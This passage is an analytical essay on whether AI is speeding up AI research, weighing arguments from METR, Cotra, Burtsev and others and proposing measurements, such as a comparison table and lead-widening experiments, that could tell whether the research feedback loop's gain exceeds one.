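The success rate in his OpenAI data could also stay flat while AI contributes more, because researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length. The data count only successes without human help, but a loop can be strong even when people step in often, as long as they do so efficiently.

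Inferring a weak loop from a steady rate of progress is even less secure. In Burtsev's weak scenario, feedback roughly doubles research productivity by the end of the five-year episode, yet capability grows no faster than at the start because research has become harder. One would therefore see rising automation and steady progress whether the gain was just above one or somewhat below it.

Noahpinion summarises other arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. If he is right, OpenAI's flat results could be followed by a sudden improvement with little warning.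 But a computer can check a proof, while many research ideas need an expensive training run to test them, so the comparison works best for the cheaper kinds of AI research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Naam's. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. She concludes from the published version that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

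The acceleration can keep compounding without ever-faster growth in people and chips only if the gain exceeds one, which METR's report doesn't establish. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work and that it has little confidence in this finding.

### Observations that would tell the cases apart

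The table compares three explanations for fast progress. "Outside inputs" are people and chips. The last two columns are for a gain that stays roughly constant.

| Observation | Only more money and chips | Gain below one | Gain above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency per 1 per cent growth in outside inputs | Steady | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising |
| Progress after outside inputs stop growing | Slows | Slows | Speeds up |
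| A 5 per cent lead after several development cycles | Shrinks | Shrinks more slowly | Widens |

Rising progress per unit of input is the easiest of these to track. It can show that something other than spending is contributing to progress, but analysts may need years to distinguish a gain above one from a high gain that is still below one. They could learn more from a period when a laboratory's inputs grow unusually slowly, perhaps because of a shortage of chips or power. If progress kept speeding up during that period, even after improvements already under way had reached new models, the gain would probably be above one.

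Measuring whether a small lead grows is the test closest to the definition of the threshold. A laboratory could give one of two similar research groups a slightly better model and let each group build its own successors with equal staff and compute. If the lead widened in percentage terms from one successor to the next, the gain would be above one. The test is expensive because the groups would have to keep their discoveries from each other. Leads between companies are a poor substitute because companies pick up each other's improvements.

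Burtsev thinks the most informative signal is whether each improvement in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one. A laboratory could check this by measuring, for every new model, how much research effort each additional ECI point adds. A rise from one model to the next would mean the loop was strengthening, though not necessarily that its gain was above one.

Shorter development cycles are harder to interpret because they don't change the threshold. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Because training runs can overlap, the time between finished models may be much shorter than the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. Measuring that delay requires knowing when researchers found each improvement and when they began using a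 model that contained it.

thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has released figures showing how the perplexity of its models after pretraining has improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI proposes using it to monitor the pace of progress and has asked other laboratories to release the same figures. The series alone has the same weakness as the ECI, because larger training runs also lower perplexity. If OpenAI also published the training compute and research staff behind each model, outsiders could start to estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than bigger budgets.
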